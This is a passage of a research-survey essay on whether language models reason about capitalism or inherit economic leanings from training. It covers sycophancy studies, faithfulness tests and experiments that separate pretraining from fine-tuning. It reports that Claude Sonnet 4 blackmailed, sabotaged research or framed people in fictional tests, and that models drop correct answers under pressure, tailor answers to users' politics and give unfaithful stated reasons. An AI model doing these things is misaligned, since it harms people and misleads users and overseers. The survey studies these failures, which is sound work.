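By these figures, a policy that raised both growth and inequality would lose about 11 points. Four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rated the fiscal stimulus, and unemployment had the largest effect on each model's ratings as well.

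The small effect of growth is probably due more to the study's design than to the model. Growth was 0.5 percentage points above the baseline in the "lower" forecast and 2 points above it in the "higher" one, so both versions were good news. For inequality, by contrast, the model had to compare a rise with a fall. In a revised version from December 2025, Chupilkin reports that high growth, low unemployment and low inequality are among the strongest preferences of most models. Low inflation and low public debt still have less influence.

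The revised result is a weaker sign of left-wing economics. Voters of every party want growth and jobs, so the clearest left-leaning elements are the preference for equality and the lower priority for inflation and debt. The effect of inflation also depended on the policy being judged. In the first version, high inflation lowered the score of an interest-rate decision by 12.9 points but those of the other policies by only 5 to 6, which makes sense because controlling inflation is a central bank's job.

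These weights are values, so a model can't get them wrong in the way it can get the effect of a minimum wage wrong. The model accepted every forecast it received. It could favour a stimulus that a conservative economist would reject even if the two agreed completely about the consequences.

### How close are models to economists?

Models' answers can also be compared with surveys of economists, although these measure professional opinion, which can be mistaken. Coupé (2024), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeatedly gave ChatGPT questions from several such surveys. GPT-3.5 gave strongly opinionated answers, while the newer GPT-4o's answers were much closer to those of an average economist. GPT-4o was still more likely than economists to agree with unorthodox views about the economics profession itself.

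Gürdal and Torul (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Silicon Experts*. They gave 15 models 885 statements that the Kent Clark Center had put to panels of leading American and European economists since 2011. The models chose from five answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They chose the economists' most common answer from 45% of the time (Grok 4.1) to 65% (Gemini 3 Flash). The average panellist gave that answer 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models gave it more often.

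Models matched the panel less well when the economists disagreed with one another. Every model also did worse on questions about what governments should do than on questions of fact, by 3 to 16 points. We would expect both results if models had learned the profession's settled views but had less information to draw on when a question depended on values or disputed evidence.

Gürdal and Torul also looked at which economists the models agreed with. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 points more likely to match an economist from the University of Chicago or the Hoover Institution, both known for market-oriented economics, than one from any other institution outside Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. For economists from those three universities, who tend to favour intervention more, the figure was 1.9 points. Ten of the 15 models agreed more with the market-oriented group. The differences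 are small, and GPT-5.2 showed almost none, but they don't support the idea that models side with left-leaning economists.

The models' explanations seemed to lean the other way. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate three economists: Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and the more market-oriented John Cochrane of Hoover. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to place each model's short explanation on the scale. On 346 questions where the imitations of Acemoglu and Cochrane clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models were closer to the imitation of Acemoglu, and only Grok 4.1 was closer to the imitation of Cochrane.

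The votes are better evidence than the explanations because they were compared with real economists' answers, whereas Claude's idea of Acemoglu may differ from his own views. The software was also imprecise. The positions it inferred from the explanations matched the panel's most common answer only 28% to 38% of the time, far less often than the models' actual votes did. Even if the result is right, Acemoglu is a mainstream economist and Nobel laureate, so a model that reasons like him is not rejecting capitalism.

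One result does resemble the pattern in the journal findings, where the accuracy gap was largest in health care and welfare. On the panel's statements about health, education and welfare, models chose "agree" 72% of the time and economists 40%. Part of this difference arises because economists often chose "strongly agree" and models almost never did. Agreeing with a statement also doesn't always mean supporting intervention. Still, models seem more likely than economists to accept a claim in these fields.

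The models also agreed with one another far more than economists do. Two models gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for two economists. So the 17 of 20 models that show the same gap on journal findings may reflect one shared tendency and should not count as 17 independent pieces of evidence.

### The case of rent control

Rent control is a useful test because it is popular on the left but not among economists. Kiwiblog's *Yes Virginia, economists can and do agree* (2022) reports that 82% of a panel of 17 leading economists in New Zealand disagreed that rent controls had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing, while 6% agreed. The Kent Clark Center asked its American panel about a similar statement on New York and San Francisco.

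Models have tended to recommend rent control anyway. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado asked models for EU policy proposals, and their answers supported rent control, higher minimum wages and progressive taxation. Those models are now old, and they were answering a different question from the economists, who judged only the effect on the supply and quality of housing. A person could accept that rent control reduces supply and still support it because it protects current tenants from being priced out.

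Asking the same model both questions would show whether the disagreement is about values or facts. It would be about values if the model's answers matched the economists' view of the effect on housing but still recommended rent control to protect tenants. If the answers recommended rent control on the grounds that it would lead to more affordable homes, they would contradict most economists on a question of fact.

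## What would count as genuine reasoning about capitalism?

A language model reasons about capitalism if good evidence and arguments shape its answers, and if it would have answered differently had they pointed the other way. Current models partly meet this standard. They often respond to evidence, but many also change their answers to suit the politics of the person asking, and the reasons they give do not reliably show what produced an answer.

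### Does a view caused by training count?

One objection is that a model can't have reasoned its way to a view it got from training. If training on 200 economics answers can move GPT-4.1 to the left or right, the arguments it then gives may only rationalise a position that somebody else chose.

The origin of a view can't settle whether it is reasonable. Human views have causes too. An economist may oppose rent control because of where she studied, and a trade unionist may favour it because of how his parents voted, but neither fact shows that their arguments are bad. Even the ability to reason has causes, and we don't distrust a correct sum because the person learned to add at school.

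A narrower argument survives this reply. Philosophers call it a debunking argument: a belief loses support if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but its reading is no reason to think so. In terms of probability,

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer if true) / P(answer if false)

where "odds" means the odds that a claim is true, and P is the probability that the model endorses it. If the model would endorse the claim equally often either way, the fraction is 1 and its endorsement tells us nothing.

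In the experiments in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, training on a taste for country music moved GPT-4.1 to the right on economics. The training would have had this effect whether or not wealth taxes work, so it gives no reason to believe the new answers. They could still be true, because a debunking argument removes a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

Other training text does depend on the facts. If minimum wages had destroyed jobs on a large scale, more studies would have found this, and a model trained on those studies would probably repeat it. It is less clear what could shape the text in the same way for a value judgement, such as how much equality is worth.

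Someone who credits models with reasoning can add that their training text includes centuries of argument about markets, and that a model can't continue a good argument well without learning something about what makes it good. A sceptic can answer that the text is also full of bad arguments, and that pretraining rewards a model for predicting those just as much. Both sides should accept that a view with an unpromising origin can become reasonable if its holder later checks it properly. That makes it possible to test how models treat reasons now:

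1. Their answers should change with good arguments and evidence.
2. Their answers should not change with the wording of a question or the user's apparent politics.
3. They should apply the same standard to claims for and against markets.
4. The reasons they state should be the ones that produced the answer.

### Do answers follow the evidence?

Models often pass a simple version of this test. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet policy questions, such as whether the United States should continue fracking, and had it write out its reasoning. It agreed more often when the prompt included evidence in favour and less often when it included evidence against, even if the wording presupposed a particular answer. Models can also give facts different weight depending on the policy. In Chupilkin's experiment, they gave more weight to forecasts of public debt when the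 policy was a tax reform.

However, a model may move towards any argument it receives. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, had GPT-4 write arguments for and against each of the 62 Political Compass statements, then gave four models each statement with one of the arguments. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average answer from a Mistral model rose from −0.28 to 0.79 with supporting arguments and fell to −0.58 with opposing ones. Answers on whether charity is better than social security for helping disadvantaged people were among those that changed most, while answers on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public were among those that changed least. The strength of an argument made a difference, so the models weren't simply agreeing with everything, but they usually followed whichever side they were shown.

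*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions with known answers to distinguish the effect of good reasons from that of pressure. If a model first answers correctly, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. If it first answers wrongly, it receives a note with relevant evidence. A good reasoner should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

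| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after reading a note | Corrected it when the user presented the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models changed their answers more readily under pressure without evidence than when given evidence. Qwen was much more selective. On one set of questions, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure reduced the rate at which it gave up correct answers by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the rate at which it corrected wrong answers by 53.7 points. Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same internal components. These are small models, but the result suggests that a company could make a chatbot's politics steadier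 while making its reasoning worse.

Larger models respond to weak reasons too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's answers to moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when the persuader relied on information and 64.4% when it relied on the views of elites. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished better between the two (27.2% and 15.1%), but appeals to empathy changed 29.3% of its answers. Empathy can be a good reason to change an answer to a moral dilemma, where someone's suffering may be the most relevant fact, but it would be a bad reason to revise a forecast of how much a tax will raise.

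The order of the evidence also affects models' conclusions, though it should make no difference. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports on models that had to decide whether to convict a defendant. The judgements of large models correlated moderately with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. However, the models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and telling them to follow the rule did not solve the problem. A model that reads two studies of a wealth tax might therefore reach a different conclusion if it read them in the other order.

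### Do answers depend on who is asking?

The case for a wealth tax is equally strong whoever asks about it, but models' answers often depend on the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. When the models had no information about the user, they were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. It fell furthest, to 14% or 15%, in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, so the ability to reason at length evidently did not keep their answers stable.

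The answers changed much less when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because models already answer as if the user leans left. When asked which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. If this is right, some of the criticism of markets in models' questionnaire answers is there to suit a researcher assumed to be left-leaning. However, the questions cover many subjects besides economics, and a model might treat "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one.

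Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, included economic and welfare policy among their 450 policy questions. They asked 13 models to comment on short news stories that contained evidence for both sides. When the prompt also described the user's political type, all 13 models moved towards the views they associated with that type. This description had more effect than the user's own argument. In one case, a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right on a scale from −10 to 10.

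The users' opinions also affected which evidence the models mentioned. The share of answers that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28% when the user stated an opinion without any political label. This is a more serious failure of reasoning than a change of tone, because the models received the same news story each time. But Fu and colleagues ran the models with as little reasoning effort as possible, so more reasoning might have reduced the effect.

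Models are more consistent on questions with settled answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which users revealed their politics through small talk. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position with every user. On abortion, GPT agreed with users on both sides, while Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and with almost nobody else. A good reasoner would also be firmer where the evidence is stronger, but developers may have trained their models to be firm on these subjects. Timoneda did not test an economic question. Models might stay consistent about a policy's measured effects, as they mostly did on climate change, but adapt to the user when asked whether the policy is fair, as some did on abortion.

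The language of the questions is another irrelevant influence, and *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its effect followed different patterns on two questionnaires. A chain of thought may make a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Qwen models generally gave less scattered answers on the Political Compass when they reasoned first, but reasoning could also move them to a different position.

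If a user cares more about growth than equality, a good adviser should take that into account when recommending a tax, but it shouldn't change the adviser's forecast of what the tax will do.

### The same standard for both sides

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes a test with 50 pairs of subjects, including socialism and capitalism, Karl Marx and Adam Smith, and regulation and deregulation. The model must argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, and a judge model compares the two texts. One fault on the judge's list is "asymmetric skepticism", which means demanding proof and caveats for one side's claims while accepting the other side's at face value. Another is bringing up complexity only when a conclusion is unwelcome.

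GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 39.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%, where 100% means no such bias in any pair. These low scores combine economics with subjects such as religion and television hosts, and they don't show which side a model favoured. Models can also raise their scores by hedging everything. When the researchers added Anthropic's instructions to be even-handed, Claude's score rose to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

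Someone who judges socialism and capitalism by the same standard may still criticise one more harshly, because the two have different histories. A cleaner test would show the model two versions of one economic study, identical except that the result favours markets in one and intervention in the other. The model should find the same weaknesses in the method both times. It could reasonably doubt one result more if that result contradicted a large body of earlier research, but not simply because of which side the result favoured.

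The results on journal findings are more encouraging. Most models tested in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* were less accurate when the evidence favoured markets, but three of the newest were not.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a chain of thought can be unfaithful by including reasons that played no part or by leaving out something that affected the answer. Suppose a model supports a tax cut because the user is a Republican, but its chain of thought discusses only investment. The explanation is unfaithful even if its claims about investment are true. Fu and colleagues told the models not to mention the user's political type, which made this kind of omission unavoidable.

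Reasoning can strengthen an influence that it should remove. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how much an option's position affected whether four small models chose it when making economic choices. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, the effect grew in three of them and became larger in the opposite direction in the fourth. An option's position is not an economic reason, so an explanation that discussed only the economics would have left out part of the cause.

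Models can also easily produce persuasive reasons. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason their way to the political answers of particular people or groups. The models matched those answers more closely after training, though some bias remained. This shows that training can steer a model's chain of thought towards the opinions it rewards. A fluent case for nationalising the railways is therefore weak evidence that the model favours nationalisation for the reasons it gives.

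People also make up reasons after the fact. An argument can be good even if it played no part in producing the conclusion, and a reader can still check it. But if a model's stated reasons didn't produce its conclusion, they don't help predict what it will say about the next case.

### Why a model's account of its own lean is weak evidence

Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* required six models to choose whether their training and responses leaned left or right, and all six chose left. Claude Opus 4.6 cited "multiple independent studies", Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned research from Pew and Stanford, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro named the Manhattan Institute. These answers may well be right, but like the chatbots' guesses about their own fine-tuning, they may only repeat what others have written.

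Language models can also easily explain whatever answer they give. Neuman and colleagues asked chatbots how strongly they would defend the existing social and political system. Gemini gave itself a higher score than it gave the typical American, and explained that its training text often praises meritocracy and the fairness of the market. DeepSeek scored itself lower than the typical American because, it said, its training text includes critiques of the system. Both descriptions would fit almost any large collection of web pages, so either chatbot could have used the other's explanation to justify the opposite score.

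DeepSeek also justified its left-leaning answers on another scale with the claim that "unchecked capitalism and individualism often deepen inequality". Economists can assess this argument, but it isn't evidence about what caused the model to give those answers.

A better test of self-knowledge would use a lean that no published study describes. Researchers could ask the version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on right-leaning economics answers whether its views on markets were to the left or right of the ordinary version's. Repeating the literature would not give the model the answer. If it correctly answered that its views were further right, it would have some knowledge of them, though not necessarily of what had changed them.

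### Can fine-tuning teach reasoning?

Some of the best evidence comes from research on ethics rather than economics. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time, and 15% of the time after training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. When the examples also tended to discuss the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. These reasons were part of the visible answer, because the researchers had turned off the separate chain of thought in the training examples.

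Adding the reasons made a clear difference, which suggests that they affected what the model learned. The training on advice about ethical dilemmas, which carried over well to other situations, also suggests that reasons matter. It worked only after Claude had rewritten the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn why a behaviour makes sense.

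This could mean that Claude learned principles and applied them to new cases, or that the reasons gave it a clearer picture of the character it was supposed to have, as the persona account would predict. In either case, Anthropic had decided in advance which conclusions were right. The economics answers used to train GPT-4.1 also included reasons, and training on them spread left-wing and right-wing views about equally well. Training with reasons can therefore help a view spread to new questions whether or not the view is correct, which leaves the debunking argument intact.

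To teach a model to reason about economics, a developer would have to reward it for following the evidence, not for favouring a particular side. The developer could train it on descriptions of real studies, some with results that favoured markets and others with results that favoured intervention, and reward forecasts that varied to match those results. Testing the model on studies published after its training would then show whether it had learned to judge evidence or had only memorised results.

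### Reasoning without consciousness or sincere belief

None of the four tests requires a model to be conscious. A chess program can find the best move without, as far as anyone knows, experiencing anything. Good reasoning doesn't require sincere belief either, since a barrister can argue well for a client she thinks is guilty. Sincere belief also doesn't show that someone has reasoned, because plenty of people sincerely hold political views they have never examined.

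An economist can check a model's argument about a wealth tax without knowing whether the model believes it. The evidence on models' beliefs in general is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what "you" think and what "Claude" thinks, even after training meant to give them Claude's values. Geng and colleagues found that, after debates with another model, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated views but 40.0% of its choices of action, while GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views and 40.6% of its choices of action. If a belief is something that guides both words and actions, these differences make it harder to say what the models believe.

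### Rent control as a worked example

Suppose a model recommends rent control for a city, arguing that it will keep homes affordable and protect current tenants. The first reason is a forecast, and the second is partly a value judgement.

To test whether the model follows evidence, researchers could show it a careful study in which landlords responded to a rent limit by selling their flats to people who wanted to live in them. The model should then forecast fewer homes for rent. If it is shown an equally careful study with the opposite result, it should raise that forecast. It should not change the forecast just because a user insists. The recommendation could stay the same throughout, since it also depends on the value judgement.

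Next, testers could ask the same question as a tenant, a landlord, a progressive Democrat and a conservative Republican, using "rent control" in half of the prompts and "a legal limit on rents" in the other half. The forecast should be the same in every version. If the landlord gets the answer that the supply of housing will fall and the tenant gets the answer that it won't, at least one answer has been tailored to the person asking.

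For the third test, researchers could add a claim that favours markets, such as that rents fall when cities let developers build more. The model should apply the same criteria to the evidence for both policies, including how long each study lasted and whether the comparison city was similar. It is applying a double standard if it calls the research on rent control "complex" but accepts a single study on new building, or the reverse.

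The last test changes the facts behind the model's stated reason. Suppose a model recommends rent control and gives protecting current tenants as its reason. The prompt could add that every tenant in the city already has a ten-year lease at a fixed rent. If the stated reason led to the recommendation, the model's support should weaken. If the model recommends the policy just as strongly and gives a new reason, the original one probably didn't lead to the recommendation.

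Two models could pass all four tests and still reach different conclusions about rent control. One might give more weight to tenants who could lose their homes, and the other to people still looking for a home.

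## Why is it hard to separate the causes?

Researchers can't yet say how much of a model's economic leaning comes from its training text and how much from fine-tuning. Companies keep most of the necessary material secret, and some of the same text is used in more than one stage of training. Even if researchers had full access, the question might have no single answer, because the effect of the training text can depend on the fine-tuning that follows it.

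### Closed training pipelines

To find out where the economic views of ChatGPT or Claude come from, an outsider would need the text the model was first trained on, its base model and its fine-tuning data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these for their main chatbots. Many experiments use Llama and Qwen models because Meta and Alibaba have released base versions of many of them, but neither company has released the text it trained them on.

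*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) finds that companies have become more secretive. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new criteria and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But companies have tended to score poorly on data in all three editions, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" about data.

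Researchers inside a company can make comparisons that outsiders can't. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied supervised fine-tuning, but no later training, to pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the finished ones on a range of safety tests. The same comparison with questions about taxes and markets would show whether Gemini's economic views also form during supervised fine-tuning.

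Outsiders can sometimes show that a closed model was trained on a particular text. Waight and colleagues picked 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media and gave several commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Messing, one of the researchers, later found much higher rates in newer models. A similar test with phrases from socialist or free-market writing could show that a model had memorised them, but not that they had affected its opinions.

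Comparing models from different companies doesn't separate the causes either, because the models differ in many ways at once. Buyl and colleagues point out that a company's home region affects its choice of training text, the languages its model supports and its rules for moderating answers.

### Text that passes between stages

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version may not separate the effects of training text and fine-tuning, because developers often fine-tune a model on answers that an earlier model wrote. These answers can carry the earlier model's views.

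*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works with two popular sets of example conversations, both compiled mainly to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and about 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers written by a model, and 67% of its relevant examples supported the policy or cause in question. After training on WildChat, a small Llama 3 model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

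An effect like this comes from the Llama model's fine-tuning. But GPT-3.5's own habits came from its pretraining and fine-tuning, so the original cause could be either stage of GPT-3.5's training.

Inherited habits can also be hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that deleting the fine-tuning examples that display an unwanted trait often works "surprisingly poorly". The traits it examines include negative emotion and confusion about dates, which it calls "hereditary". If political views behave the same way, a developer could delete every openly political example and still pass on a political leaning.

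Text also moves in the other direction, from fine-tuning to pretraining. Dolma 1.7, an open pretraining corpus, includes FLAN, a large collection of instructions and answers. The web also contains chatbot answers that people have posted and pages written by chatbots, such as Grokipedia's. A new base model may therefore have learned some of its economic views from text by older tuned models, so if it leans one way, human writing isn't necessarily the cause.

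### Why "what share is due to data?" may have no answer

Suppose researchers could train four versions of a model, one for each combination of balanced or skewed training text and neutral or slanted fine-tuning. The table gives invented scores for each version's economic lean, where 0 means no lean and higher numbers mean stronger criticism of markets.

| | Neutral tuning | Slanted tuning |
|---|---|---|
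| Balanced data | 0 | 1 |
| Skewed data | 1 | 6 |

Skewed data add 1 point if the tuning is neutral and 5 points if it is slanted. The same is true of slanted tuning, which adds 1 point after balanced data and 5 after skewed data. The extra effect of having both is called the interaction:

interaction = 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 4

These four points belong to neither cause alone. Replacing the skewed data in the last model would reduce its lean from 6 to 1, so the data seem responsible for five-sixths of the lean. Replacing the slanted tuning instead would have the same effect, so the tuning seems responsible for five-sixths as well. The two shares add up to 167% because both include the same four points.

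Following the order of training would give 1 point to the data and 5 to the fine-tuning. We could instead average over both orders, which gives 3 points to each. The shares then add up, but only because averaging splits the interaction equally by convention.

Marks and colleagues' account of personas suggests how such an interaction could arise. Skewed training data might include many critics of capitalism, but a neutrally tuned assistant would seldom write like them. Slanted tuning could make it do so. If the data were balanced, the model would have learned fewer such voices, so the same tuning would have less effect.

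Bhatia and colleagues found an interaction of this kind between two stages of fine-tuning. For preference tuning, they created 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they used direct preference optimization, a common method, rewarding support for immigration raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 in a model that already leaned that way. Rewarding opposition moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration. The effect of the preference data therefore depended on what the model had learned before.

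The choice of scale can also produce an interaction. Suppose skewed data and slanted tuning each add exactly 1 to the log-odds of an anti-market answer, starting from 0. The probability of that answer is 50% with neither, 73% with one and 88% with both. Skewed data then seem to add 23 percentage points with neutral tuning but only 15 with slanted tuning, although they add 1 to the log-odds in both cases. Researchers should therefore publish the scores of all four models, not just a percentage for each cause.

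### Crossing base models with fine-tuning data

The invented table is an example of a crossed design, in which researchers combine every version of one cause with every version of another. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study 32 cognitive biases, such as loss aversion and sensitivity to how a choice is framed. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and repeated each combination three times.

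Models with the same base model had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well models fall into groups, they scored 0.104 when grouped by base model and 0.028 when grouped by fine-tuning data. The difference suggests that pretraining influences the biases more than fine-tuning does, but the groups are loose even at the higher score. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

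This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training text, because OLMo and T5 also have different architectures. To save money, the team used a fine-tuning method that changes fewer of the model's parameters, and cut one of the fine-tuning datasets from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could have made fine-tuning look less important. Neither dataset was designed to change the models' biases, and a more slanted one might have had a larger effect.

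In a study closer to politics, Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families separately on WildChat and Alpaca. They then asked the models 550 questions about values, including some on immigration, abortion and climate change. They reached almost the opposite conclusion, that supervised fine-tuning largely determines the positions a model takes. Standard preference tuning changed these positions much less, probably because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions, though one method increased support for action on climate change by 0.27.

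Both conclusions could be right, because the experiments measured different things. Learning to stay neutral on immigration may take only a few thousand examples, while susceptibility to framing may depend on patterns the model learned across its whole training text. For the same reason, neither result can be assumed to hold for economics. Bhatia and colleagues did not separate the effect of the training text from the effects of other differences between Llama and Qwen, and they left the role of pretraining to later research.

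A proper version for economics might compare two corpora and two tuning recipes, with three repetitions, which would require six pretraining runs and twelve fine-tuning runs. If each run took as long as it did for the larger Olmo 3 model (47 days for pretraining and nine for fine-tuning), running them one after another on the same computers would take 390 days. Smaller models would take less computing to train, but might not lean the same way as large ones.

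### Measuring at every checkpoint

A cheaper approach is to test checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints for social stereotypes. Each test compared the probabilities a checkpoint assigned to two sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent.

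In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and all of fine-tuning. The preference was stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training text, which suggests the model learned it from ordinary word patterns.

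Opinions on capitalism may not develop on the same schedule as links between nationalities and adjectives. A model can learn such a link from a pattern of words alone, while a view on rent control may combine several claims about tenants, landlords and supply. Yahia and colleagues also tried a test that required answers, but the early checkpoints often failed to give valid answers even after five examples, much as base models do on political questionnaires.

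The method has been used on politics at a few points in training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compares Olmo 3 after pretraining and after each of several stages of fine-tuning. The model's positions on the eight policy issues, including free-market policy, changed in strength but not in direction. This is consistent with a political lean that begins in pretraining, but the study covers only one family of models, and the base model's answers were unreliable.

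Checkpoints show when a lean appears, but not what caused it. In the invented example, the score would rise from 0 to 1 during pretraining and from 1 to 6 during fine-tuning. A researcher might conclude that the pretraining text hardly mattered, even though balanced pretraining text would have prevented most of the final lean.

### Removing documents and retraining

The most direct way to test the influence of some documents is to train a model without them. This measures a causal effect, but every comparison needs another trained model. Yahia and colleagues avoided training new models by using DataDecide, a published collection of models that differ only in their pretraining data. They compared 25 models with about a billion parameters each, including some trained on Dolma 1.7 with one source left out.

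Removing Reddit from the training data brought the model's gender preferences closer to neutral on two tests, but it moved racial preferences in opposite directions on the same tests. Whether Reddit made the model more biased therefore depended on the kind of bias and the test.

The effects of mixing data were just as irregular. On one test, where 50% means no preference for stereotypes, models scored as follows:

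| Share of the data from DCLM-Baseline (the rest from Dolma 1.7) | Preference for stereotypes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

If each corpus contributed a fixed amount, the scores would rise or fall steadily. Yahia and colleagues read the irregular pattern as a sign that the effects of data don't simply add up, but chance could also explain it. When they compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data, scores on this test had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. Most of the differences in the table are no larger than we would expect from that variation.

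The DataDecide models would be a good way to test Hall's suggestion that models learned their hostility to capitalism from Reddit. Researchers could compare how the models trained with and without Reddit data rate pairs of sentences, one for markets and one against. The models already exist, so the test would take little compute, but results from small base models can't show what a large chatbot would say.

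Removing a view from a corpus is harder than removing a website. For *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences that supported particular facts, such as those naming both Warsaw and Poland, and trained a new model. Its accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The model could apparently still guess many answers from indirect evidence. Some answers even improved because there were fewer wrong ones to choose from. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, the model was more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital.

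A tendency to criticise markets would be even harder to isolate. It might come from articles about poverty, novels about factory owners and jokes about landlords, which may not mention economic policy at all. If researchers removed these texts, they would also remove much of the model's information about work and housing.

### Tracing an answer to documents

Retraining a large model without each document in turn is impossible, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result. In simplified form,

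influence = a · H⁻¹d

where d is a list of the changes to the model's internal numbers that would make the document easier to predict, and a is the same list for the answer. H describes how the model's overall prediction error curves as these numbers change. A high score means that learning from the document should also make the answer more likely.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would reduce the error, but developers usually stop earlier. It also treats documents one at a time. If ten thousand articles make the same complaint about landlords, removing any one would change almost nothing, even though together they might have produced the model's view.

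H is too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on models whose relevant training sentences they knew. At best, 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the grammatical pattern being tested, but for another pattern the best figure was 30%. For facts in Wikipedia it was 26%, though many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as ones that mentioned Paris but not France. The project used 1,730 GPU hours, even though its models were tiny by current standards and the team searched only a sample of their training text.

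*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) applied influence methods to a subject that involves values, animal welfare. The researchers trained a small Llama model on 118 passages about animal welfare that volunteers had added to Wikipedia, and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They then ranked the passages by how much each had helped the model predict questions about animal welfare. In each of five runs, the top ten were all passages the volunteers had added.

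This result is weaker evidence about values than the title suggests. The random passages had nothing to do with animal welfare, so a defence of battery cages might have beaten them too. A similar study of economic views could have the same problem, because essays for and against rent control share most of their vocabulary. Brazilek and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured how well the model predicts text, not what a chatbot says.

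A better measure would compare opposite answers:

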